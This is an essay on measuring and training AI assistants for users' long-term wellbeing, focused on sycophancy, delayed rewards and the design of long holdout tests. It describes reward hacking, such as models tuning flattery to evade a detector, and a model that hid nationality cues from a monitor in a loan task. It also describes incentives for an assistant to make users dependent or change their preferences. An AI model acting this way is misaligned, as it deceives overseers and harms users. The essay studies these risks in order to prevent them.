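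Comparing many small experiments can also mislead. If random assignment happens to put slightly more contented people in one of two groups, that group will approve more and also do better later, even if both groups have the identical assistant. Over hundreds of small experiments, approval would then seem to improve people's lives. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to split each experiment's participants at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, so that chance differences in the two halves are unrelated.

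Companies also stop tests early when the results look bad, so they have little long-run data on harmful versions. OpenAI was clearly right to withdraw the April 2025 update within days, but as a result nobody can know how six months of using that model would have affected people.

Finally, an assistant keeps affecting users after the early measurement. If a company measures users on day 14, flattery on day 60 can't affect their later outcome through anything measured that day. Strictly speaking, surrogacy fails for any permanent change to the assistant, so the company needs a further assumption, for example that the effect grows along a known curve. The alternative is to keep some users on the old version for months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

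### Training on the surrogate

A surrogate that works for judging finished versions may stop working when developers train on it. The past data reflect the ways earlier updates happened to change the measurement, but training searches for any way to change it, including ways that never appeared in the data. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then starts sending everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but no longer for the reasons that made it a good predictor.

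The repaired index from the invented example could fail in the same way. It predicts the later outcome as 0.5 × approval − 0.3 × measured flattery, where an automated detector measures the flattery. Suppose the detector used to catch all of it. A model trained to score well on the index learns to praise weak plans in a measured tone with a few caveats, and the detector now catches only a fifth. For an update that raises approval by 0.2 through one unit of flattery,

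predicted effect = 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.04

The actual effect is still −0.20. Adding the second measurement fixed the index for evaluating versions that were not trained on it, but training on both measurements brought back the original mistake and would make it harder to notice.

The risk from errors in an index depends on how heavily the company optimizes for it. Choosing between two finished assistants by their index scores leaves little room to exploit those errors, while thousands of training updates leave a great deal. Testing dozens of candidates and keeping the top scorer falls somewhere in between, because the winner's score tends to be inflated by error.

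Teachers who coach students for a known exam create the same problem, and Carrell and West mention a proposal to use entirely new questions each time the test is given. A developer could write new weak business plans for each release and keep them out of training. This would prevent a model from learning the particular plans, but the test would still cover only the kinds of flattery that someone had thought to look for.

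## Judging over a long period and training for it

A company that finds out how its users are doing after six months can compare finished versions and release the one whose users are better off, or it can reward a model in training for answers that led to good outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to do both by offering at least one opt-in mode "optimized and evaluated for long-term well-being", with rewards for less regret and for progress towards the user's goals.

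Training a model on later outcomes carries different risks from using those outcomes to choose among finished versions. Choosing lengthens only the evaluation horizon, while training lengthens the optimization horizon too, so the model can also earn its reward by changing the user.

### What a longer reward covers

Suppose *s* is the situation when the assistant answers, including the user's habits and tastes, *a* is the answer, and *r* is the reward. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The two training objectives are

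one step: choose *a* to maximize *r*(*s*, *a*)

discounted sum: choose *a* to maximize *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the one after) + …

What happens to the user after the reward doesn't affect an answer's score under the one-step objective. The discounted sum also includes later rewards, which depend on what the user is like by then, so an answer scores higher if it changes her into someone who gives higher rewards.

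In an invented example, a man regularly asks an assistant for help with spreadsheets. Each step is a week, and the reward is the number of thumbs-up he gives. If the assistant explains the formulas, he gives 8 this week, but he learns from the explanations and gives only 3 a week afterwards. If it does the work for him, he doesn't learn, and he gives 7 this week and 9 a week afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later weeks together count 9 times as much as the first.

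explaining: 8 + 9 × 3 = 35

doing the work: 7 + 9 × 9 = 88

One-step training slightly favours explaining, while the discounted sum strongly favours keeping him dependent.

A company could choose a better reward than thumbs-up ratings, such as users' monthly answers about how satisfied they are with their lives. But those answers depend on users' standards, which the assistant can also change. Measuring bank balances instead would avoid this problem, but an assistant could raise a user's balance by talking them out of everything they enjoy spending money on.

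### Why changing the user can pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it also converts him, and every later showing scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total for showing him conspiracy theories over *H* steps is

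−100 + 100 × (*H* − 1) = 100 × (*H* − 2)

This gives a net loss over one step, no net change over two, and a net gain over three or more. With a discount factor γ and no final step, it gives a net gain whenever γ is above 0.5.

The general argument has five premises:

1. People's preferences change, and an assistant's answers can change them.
2. Each reward reflects the user's preferences at the time.
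3. Training on a sum of rewards credits an answer with later rewards, including any that are higher because the user has changed.
4. Some changed users give higher rewards, on average, than they would ever have given unchanged, however well the assistant served them.
5. Training finds the behaviour that earns the most.

The first four imply that the best-scoring behaviour over a long enough period includes changing the user, even if that lowers the score at first. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, fully predictable effects and changes that can't be reversed. Real people are less predictable and sometimes change their minds again, so the proof shows that the incentive can exist, not how common it is.

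The fifth premise doesn't always hold. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the reward, and *revealed* if a model would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. One-step training can hide the incentive to convert Bob, because the model never gets credit for what he enjoys later.

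The argument also doesn't show that changing people is wrong. The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise, tries it once on an assistant's advice and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. A developer who wants to allow influence towards exercise but not towards conspiracy theories therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable, because the ratings can be the same in both cases.

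### One-step training can reward influence too

If Bob gives his rating after reading the conspiracy theory, he already believes it, so even a single step scores +100. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this case, because raters always judge an answer after reading it. A model can win the comparison by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Meta's engineers rewarded their model only for its next reply, but that wouldn't stop it from learning to flatter.

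A longer horizon can even remove some bad incentives. A system that optimizes only for the next step keeps recommending clickbait, but one that accounts for the later loss of engagement may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Training over a longer horizon would discourage flattery if users' later ratings fell because they grew tired of it or discovered the harm, but would encourage it if they came to like it more. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood compared with the neutral group, so a reward based on that feeling would have favoured flattery more as the weeks passed.

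A developer could instead judge everything by the user's initial preferences. But if Bob had already been a believer when he first used the system, it would keep him believing even if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it. Judging by the café owner's stated goal has the same weakness if she learns in the second month that she doesn't want to run a café.

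The paper compares eight objectives, and each can fail either by rewarding undesirable influence or by forbidding almost everything. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the user would find at least as good as having no assistant, which in Bob's case means the assistant does nothing.

### Approval that looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the one-step objective and ask an overseer to do the looking ahead. (The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) The model chooses its action to maximize

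immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what actually happens. Someone who has run a café might approve of the advice to count passers-by because she can see how it would help, and the score stays the same whether the café later thrives or fails. Making the owner dependent earns nothing unless the overseer mistakes it for help.

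The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, each with a way to cheat that took more than one step. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a simple program on a grid.

| Task | How to cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are very easy to pass | Passed its own tests but did badly on better ones | Lower measured reward, better programs |
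| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | Learned to do this without alerting the monitor | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then push in two | Cheated when the training horizon was long | Pushed in one box |

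In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues made the applicant's nationality predict the right decision every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model never mentioned nationality, but it described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Writing this description, the first step, increased the model's reward only through its effect on the second step, the loan decision. The researchers removed that link and left the rewards for each step unchanged.

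A model trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA will also almost always lead to less measured reward than ordinary training. This did no harm in the coding task, where the extra reward came from cheating. In the grid task, however, the program needed a longer training horizon to do well when the approval was very noisy. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think developers can still catch and correct most cheating.

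They also say that it can't eliminate sycophancy. A model can flatter in a single step, so it can still earn approval by making an answer look more useful than it is. Like a paid rater, the overseer has no data on the answer's actual results.

### Who predicts the future

Hindsight simulation uses a world model for this job. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant can't distort the world model's predictions if the world model never sees the conversation. An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues points to a weakness. They repeated the loan task but based the approval of each summary on the decision a fixed, untrained copy of the decision-maker reached after reading it. The cheating came back, because a summary scored well if its tone nudged the copy towards the profitable decision.

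Hindsight simulation has the same weakness, because the simulated customer's choice still depends on what the assistant says. No method can remove that influence entirely, because advice works by changing what people do.

| Method | Who predicts the future | What the assistant can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | The rater | The rater's expectations |
| MONA | The overseer | The overseer's expectations, through the answer under review |
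| Hindsight simulation | A world model | The simulated user's choices |
| Training on real outcomes | Nobody, since the company waits | The user's choices, habits and standards |

Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer, for much more capable systems, to rely on an overseer's foresight and tackle sycophancy by other means. Hindsight seems more useful for reducing flattery in current assistants, because it gives the rater facts that an overseer would lack. But the shopping experiments fixed the customer's requirement in advance, so the assistant could gain nothing by changing what the customer wanted. An assistant rated by real users after six months could gain by changing what they want.

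### Rewards that stop when the conversation does

Some developers already train models to look several turns ahead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that asks what people need instead of guessing. Under a one-step reward, a clarifying question tends to lose to a full answer, even one that rests on wrong assumptions. They therefore score each reply by what follows from it:

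reward for a reply = average, over simulated continuations, of (task success − length penalty + judge's score)

GPT‑4o mini plays the user for up to three further turns. Task success is measured by comparing the result with a known solution, and another language model judges how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. A reply with complete but wrong code was rated better for immediate helpfulness, but a reply that asked about the user's requirements scored much higher once the next turns were counted.

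Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model in this way on writing, coding and mathematics. On average, task performance was 18.5% better and interactivity 46.3% better than with the best untrained version. The gains were smaller in absolute terms. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of working programs rose from 11% to 13%. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time spent fell by 10.4%. One person said of the original model, "The AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything." But the trained model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On unambiguous questions from another dataset, it answered directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% before training.

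The paper describes this as optimizing for long-term interaction, but "long-term" here means the rest of the conversation. The simulated user only writes messages and never acts on the advice, for example by signing a lease. The scoring also needs a known solution, which advice about opening a café doesn't have. A developer might instead count a finished business plan as success. An assistant could then get the top score by asking good questions about the menu and decor and quickly helping the owner finish a polished plan, even if the café would attract too few customers.

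### One outcome, a thousand answers

A developer who trains on what happens after the conversation has to work out which answers contributed to the outcome. Suppose the café owner receives 1,000 answers over six months and then reports that she is doing well. The simplest method would make all 1,000 more likely, including the praise for her plan and a recipe for lentil soup. Data from enough users would distinguish the answers that help from those that merely happened to be there, but this can take a very large number of users.

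A common rule of thumb is that detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations takes about 16 / *d*² people in each group. If one better answer improves the six-month outcome by 0.01 standard deviations (an invented and probably generous figure), detecting it takes

16 / 0.01² = 160,000 people per group

If a new version improves 20 such answers for each user and the effects add up, the total is 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting that takes

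16 / 0.2² = 400 people per group

Finding out whether a version is better is therefore much easier than finding out which of its answers made it better. A company can choose a release without knowing which answers helped, but training depends on knowing this.

The delay would also slow training. Han and colleagues at Meta updated their model about 10,000 times. If each update had to wait six months for new outcomes, training would take 5,000 years. In practice, a developer would use past outcomes to build a reward model that predicts long-run outcomes from a conversation, then train the assistant on those predictions. The predictions would be a surrogate, with the risks described earlier.

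Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that feedback becomes rarer and noisier as the time horizon grows, and that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement. Their proposal doesn't include a trained model. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collect ratings after people act, but use them only for measurement.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training on delayed results in a setting where AI agents run a business. The problem is easier there because the researchers can restart a day, which nobody can do with the café owner's Monday. They return the business to the same morning and let it continue four times with the same random events, so differences between the results reflect the agent's decisions. Even so, if all four attempts fail, a simple pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. With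 one early setup, the agent beat a reference run 8.3% of the time. At that rate, about 71% of groups of four would contain no success.

The difficulty of assigning credit also gives users some protection. If a training process can't identify which answer helped someone six months later, it will also have difficulty identifying which answer made someone dependent. Simulated users would weaken this protection, because a developer can run them as often as needed to identify such answers.

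### Choosing among finished versions

This leaves a middle course, in which the company trains on quick judgements, perhaps with an overseer's foresight, and uses later outcomes only to choose what to release. The pressure from choosing releases can be compared with the pressure from training by counting *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 8 candidates takes three such answers, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so each choice conveys at most 3 bits about what scores well. Han and colleagues kept the best of four answers in each round, which conveys up to 2 bits per prompt. Even with a single prompt per round, 10,000 rounds would allow 20,000 bits. A company that chose among 8 candidates every month would need more than 500 years to match that.

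Selection is also limited to the available candidates. If one candidate in a thousand had a habit of slowly making users dependent, the chance of finding one among 8 would be about 0.8%. Training on the later outcome, however, could gradually turn a slight tendency into such a habit.

But repeated choices add up. Suppose flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with the score that decides which candidate is released. The top scorer of 8 is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean score, so it will be about 0.7 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If each new set of 8 candidates starts from the previous winner and varies just as much, after twelve releases the assistant will be about 8.5 standard deviations more flattering than the original average.

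Krueger and colleagues show how selection can undo the benefit of one-step training. In their experiment, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary one-step learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these populations learned to cooperate, although each program was still rewarded only for the current round. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more likely.

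Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it has the same structure as accepting a lower rating today to make a user more dependent tomorrow. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can amplify drift, but not how much it would do so in real life. The Meta team that trained on the next reply and chose versions by a week of use had a similar setup, with far fewer rounds of selection.

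Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited another. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news service. For assistants, it would mean testing each version on people whose habits formed with a different version. That would also hide the lasting harm that a long test should find.

A company could reduce the pressure by using the long-run outcome only as a veto. It would choose a version on other grounds, then release it widely only if users did no worse over the following months. Each verdict gives at most one bit of information about the outcome, and a version gains nothing by scoring far above the threshold. But engineers will still want to know why a version failed, and the changes they make to the training as a result will carry more information about the outcome into the next version.

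## What a test lasting weeks would need

To block a release based on later outcomes, a company has to follow people using the old and new versions long enough to see a difference. A large developer could run the following test in four to eight weeks.

### The design

The company should assign each person one version of the assistant for the whole test, rather than assigning a version to each conversation. Flattery may do harm by changing people's habits, and someone who gets the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday brings the same habits to both. Assigning versions by account also gives a person the same version on their phone and laptop, but it excludes people who don't sign in, because the company can't follow them from week to week.

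Half the participants stay on the old version as a holdout. Comparing people only with their own earlier answers would not be enough, because everyone may be lonelier in January, whichever version they use.

The length of the test is a compromise. If effects build up as slowly as in the earlier social media example, where one week captured 15% of the final effect, a four-week test would capture 48% and an eight-week test 73%. Eight weeks is too short to find out whether a café survives, but long enough for many people to sign a lease or make up with a sister.

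The company also has to choose its outcomes before the test begins:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Reason for measuring it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions regretted | People name a decision in week 1 and say in the last week what they did and whether they would do it again | They can't choose only decisions that went well |
| Conflicts repaired | Whether they have spoken to the other person, and whether the quarrel is over | Willingness to apologise may come to nothing |
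| Skill without the assistant | A ten-minute task at the start and end, with no assistant | Help from the assistant would hide a loss of skill |
| Reliance | How often they asked a person or checked a fact before acting | Hours of use can rise because the assistant has improved |
| Wellbeing | A short standard questionnaire | It may pick up harms that nobody predicted |

It should publish the questions, the analysis and the result that would block the release. Otherwise, it could emphasize whichever outcome looked best. The wording needs care too. Ibrahim and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but at the start they asked people about seeking advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, and later about the particular chatbot they had been using. Because these were different questions, the researchers left the starting answers out of their main analysis of that outcome. (Including them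 led to the same conclusion.)

After the test, everyone would get the same version for a month and answer the questions again. Any remaining difference between the groups would be a lasting effect of the version they had before. The company could also pay some randomly chosen participants to stop using the assistant for two weeks, to see whether they go back to asking friends.

Finally, the company should analyse heavy and vulnerable users separately. It has to define heavy users by how much they used the assistant in the month *before* the test, because a version that draws people in will turn some of them into heavy users during it. To identify vulnerable users, it could ask people a few questions about loneliness and mental health when they sign up.

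### How many people

For an average score, the exact version of the earlier rule of thumb is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. For a harm that either happens to someone or doesn't, with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the two groups, the formula is

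people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| *d* = 0.20 | 392 |
| *d* = 0.05 | About 6,270 |
| A harm rising from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000 users | About 431,000 |

The three-week sycophancy trial found an effect of roughly 0.20 on satisfaction with social life. Successive versions of a real assistant will usually differ less than the two assistants in that trial, so 0.05 is a more sensible target.

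The larger sample also makes a favourable result more convincing. If a test with 392 people per group found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would still include harms of up to 0.14. With 6,270 per group, it would include harms only up to about 0.035. A company that treated "no significant difference" as a pass could get even a harmful version through by running a small enough test. It should instead require the interval to exclude any harm above a size chosen in advance.

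If only 5% of people answer the final survey, 6,270 answers per group would take about 125,000 invitations per group. The low response rate could also bias the comparison, because people who like a flattering assistant may be more willing to answer its maker's survey. The company can avoid this by inviting people first and randomly assigning a version only to those who agree. If 5% agree and 84.3% of them finish, the completion rate among people with an assistant in the three-week trial, the company would need about 300,000 invitations in total, compared with 250,000 if it invited people only to the final survey. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the version can't have influenced who volunteered.

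Two adjustments to the number of people needed roughly cancel out. Testing five outcomes increases the chance of a false positive, and using a stricter threshold of 1% for each raises the number per group from 6,270 to about 9,340. Adjusting for people's starting scores lowers it. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the company needs only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people, or about 4,760 per group.

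If the rare harm rose from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, it would affect 200,000 more people among a billion users. Detecting that rise would take two groups of 431,000 people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so the two groups together would be less than 0.1% of them. A company with a million users could barely run this test, because it would need about 86% of them to take part.

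Surveys are unsuitable for measuring such harms. At a 5% response rate, the company would have to invite 8.6 million people per group, and people in a crisis may be the least likely to reply. The company would instead have to search conversations automatically for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported figures. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, the rates would appear to be 2.0 and 2.2 per 1,000 users instead of 1.0 and 1.2, and the test would need about 820,000 people per group.

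Studying subgroups reduces the numbers further. If a tenth of the 6,270 people in each group are heavy users, that gives 627 per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.16. If 2% are vulnerable, that gives only 125 per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.35. The company would have to recruit extra heavy users and extra vulnerable people.

### Dropout, other assistants and consent

In the three-week trial, 15.7% of people with an assistant didn't complete all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed people in the group they had been assigned to, whether or not they finished (*intention to treat*). But their method for handling missing answers assumes that the information collected explains whose answers are missing. That assumption would be wrong if an assistant talked someone into quitting her job and she then stopped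 answering surveys.

Missing survey answers could hide a large difference between the two versions. In an invented example, each version has 1,000 users, of whom 900 answer the last survey. In each group, 90 of those who answer regret a decision, so both versions appear to have a regret rate of 10%. If all 100 missing users of the new version had regrets and none of the old version's did, the true rates would be 19% and 9%. The reverse is equally possible. To narrow this range, the company could randomly choose 50 of the missing people in each group, pay them well for a five-minute phone call, and count each answer twice.

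Participants will also use other companies' assistants. If this halved the effect from 0.05 to 0.025, the test would need four times as many people, or about 25,000 per group. The smaller effect is arguably the right one for the release decision, since people will still use other assistants after the release. But it understates the effect on people who use only the company's assistant, so the company should ask participants at the start whether they use others and report results separately for those who don't.

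Asking everyone about five outcomes every week would annoy them and might change their behaviour. Each person could instead answer questions on two randomly chosen outcomes, though the company would then need 2.5 times as many people to get the same number of answers on each outcome. Some participants should receive only the final survey. If their answers differ from those of people surveyed throughout, the earlier surveys have had an effect.

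A file linking someone's survey answers to her conversations could reveal a great deal about her marriage. Most of the analysis doesn't need such a file, because a random code can connect her answers to the version of the assistant she used without including anything she typed. When researchers do need to know what people did next, Gebreegziabher and colleagues offer a good model. Their browser extension keeps the browsing history on the participant's own computer and asks to share it only when it becomes relevant. It shows her the exact period the upload would cover, and she can refuse. People will probably refuse most often when the history is embarrassing, so the main results shouldn't depend on this data.

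Consent is harder, because a full explanation could spoil the test. Someone who knows that her assistant may be flattering her will discount its praise. A company could tell people that they will get one of two versions for eight weeks, that one may be more agreeable or more critical than they are used to, and that they can leave at any time. It could explain the rest afterwards. An independent ethics board should approve the plan, as Stanford's did for the three-week trial. The company should also test only versions it would otherwise release, because it would be wrong to make an assistant more flattering just to measure the damage.

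Excluding vulnerable people from the test would protect them for eight weeks, then expose all of them to a version nobody had tested on people like them. It seems better to try the version on simulated users in distress first, then include vulnerable volunteers with closer monitoring and a lower threshold for stopping.

### Models that change every few weeks

A company may also replace the new version before the test is over. Nine changes to ChatGPT's everyday model between January and October 2026 can be dated from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) and press reports:

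| Date in 2026 | Change | Days since the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | New personality instructions for GPT‑5.2 Instant | – |
| 10 February | GPT‑5.2 Instant updated | 19 |
| 3 March | GPT‑5.3 Instant | 21 |
| 16 March | GPT‑5.3 Instant updated | 13 |
| 5 May | GPT‑5.5 Instant | 50 |
| 28 May | GPT‑5.5 Instant updated | 23 |
| About 7 August | GPT‑5.6 Luna, for free users | About 71 |
| 7 October | GPT‑6 Luna, for free users | About 61 |
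| 29 October | GPT‑6 Luna updated | 22 |

The August date comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users, adds new safeguards* (2026), and the October dates from Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The average gap is 35 days, and five of the eight gaps are shorter than four weeks. New model numbers came out about two to three months apart, so an eight-week test could just have finished before the next one. But OpenAI had usually revised the model by then, often changing its tone, which is what the test is about.

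One remedy is to freeze both versions for participants while everyone else gets the updates. Keeping the old models running for this takes computing power. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI as saying it will generally retire models "two generations back" to free up capacity. Still, GPT‑5.6 Sol was due to stay in ChatGPT until 23 December, almost 24 weeks after paying users first got it on 9 July. An eight-week holdout would fit into that period if it began when the successor arrived.

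The company could also keep the holdout on the old version while the other group receives every update. A difference after three months would then be the combined effect of all the updates. This wouldn't show which update was responsible, but it could detect an assistant becoming slightly more flattering with each release, which a series of short A/B tests would miss. The result may come too late for the model that people started with, but it could still help with the next model, which will probably reuse much of the same training.

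### The price of waiting

Delaying a release also does harm when the new version is better. According to Help Net Security, in OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT‑5.6 Luna was about 62% less likely to give an answer with a factual error than the model it replaced. Holding Luna back for eight weeks would have left hundreds of millions of people with the less accurate model.

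A company can instead release the new version to most people while the holdout stays on the old one, and withdraw it if it does worse in the test. As an invented example, suppose the new version has a 90% chance of being better than the old one by 1 point per user per week, and a 10% chance of being worse. The company would use it for 24 weeks, and the test takes 8 weeks. The table shows the expected gain per user.

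| Policy | If a bad version costs 5 points a week | If a bad version costs 15 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once, without a test | +9.6 | −14.4 |
| Test for eight weeks, then release if better | +14.4 | +14.4 |
| Release at once with a holdout, withdraw if worse | +17.6 | +9.6 |

Releasing during the test is best if the harm is the smaller one, and waiting is best if it is the larger one. The two policies do equally well at 9 points. The calculation assumes that the test is always right and that withdrawing a bad version ends its harm immediately. Waiting looks better if some of the harm, such as a divorce, is permanent. A company could therefore release most updates with a holdout and delay only those that substantially change how the assistant gives personal advice.

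It isn't always obvious which version of an assistant is better. OpenAI's update of 29 October was meant to make free ChatGPT's answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on the company's mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI's release note did not compare how much the two versions flatter people. Users might be better or worse off with fewer compliments and slightly more mistakes. Asking them eight weeks later which decisions they regret would capture both effects in one measure, whereas anyone using separate benchmarks has to guess how to weigh them.

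### Cheaper partial measures

Opt-in testing is the simplest alternative. After the GPT‑4o rollback, OpenAI said it planned in some cases to let interested users try a model before launch and give direct feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Such testers can report that a model feels off, as OpenAI's own testers did in 2025. But they are probably keener than most users, and there is no comparison group. If a harm affects one person in 1,000, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of 200 testers will experience it.

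In a staged release, the company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if a measure crosses a set limit. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. Such monitoring works for harms that appear in conversations within days. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a company tests a harmless version at the 5% level after each of five weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It can require stronger evidence in the early weeks, or accept some false alarms because an unnecessary pause does less damage than a missed harm.

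A standing panel would be better at detecting slow effects. Several thousand volunteers would answer the same few questions every month, and the company would randomly assign them to versions as new ones came out. It would recruit them only once and would already have their starting scores when each test began. Members might get better at noticing flattery with practice, so the company should replace some of them regularly.

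Outside researchers can look for problems that a company would prefer not to find. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in mental health crises. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymized information about how real people seek such support. Both companies and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that most evaluators test. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less obvious cases, such as role-play about suicide.

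This access made the simulations more realistic, but a simulated user has no life after the conversation to study. To measure long-run outcomes, researchers would need survey answers from real people and a record of which version each person was randomly assigned. A company could provide both without sharing any conversations.

If a company is unwilling to run the full test, the best substitute is probably a staged release combined with a standing panel. The staged release could catch sudden, severe harms, and the panel could catch slow changes across many users. Both could still miss a slow harm to a small minority.

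### What companies check now

OpenAI's checks have improved considerably since April 2025, when it had no release test for sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, it promised to add one and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B test results were good. In October 2025, it introduced automatically graded tests for mental health and *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. By the release of GPT‑5.1, it had made both tests part of its standard safety review.

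The newer versions of these tests simulate long conversations with users who try to draw the model into unsafe answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a slight, statistically insignificant decline on emotional reliance compared with the previous model. The company also saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during "online experimentation". The card's account of that experiment doesn't include its length or how the users were doing afterwards.

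OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvement on the same three subjects and includes emotional reliance among its separate tests for users under 18. In September 2026, OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts to evaluate answers in realistic conversations. The card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists both this benchmark and the simulated users.

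These tests can detect when an assistant tells a lonely person that he needs no one else, but they don't measure what happens after the conversation ends. The simulated-user tests measure the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, and a message can comply with every policy and still help someone put off ringing a friend. Since October 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models have included a section called "Respect real-world ties", which is meant to support people's connections to the wider world. Whether an assistant supports those connections depends partly on what its users do after they close the app.

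OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial shows that a test lasting weeks is practical, but it didn't compare an old version with its replacement. Meta's tests made that comparison, though typically for only a week. Anthropic's study of disempowerment had no random assignment, so it can't show what a new version would change.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* She accuses the company of concealing features that make ChatGPT extremely obliging and flattering so that users, including minors, stay on the platform as long as possible. Because the accusation concerns design and disclosure, a victory for the state wouldn't necessarily require anyone to run a long test.

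Lawsuits like this could encourage or discourage such tests. A company that had run one and acted on the result would have a good answer to the charge that it ignored the harm. But if it found harm and released the version anyway, the test would give the plaintiffs their best evidence, so the company's lawyers may prefer that it not run one. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring companies to register long tests before they start and to publish the results whatever they show.
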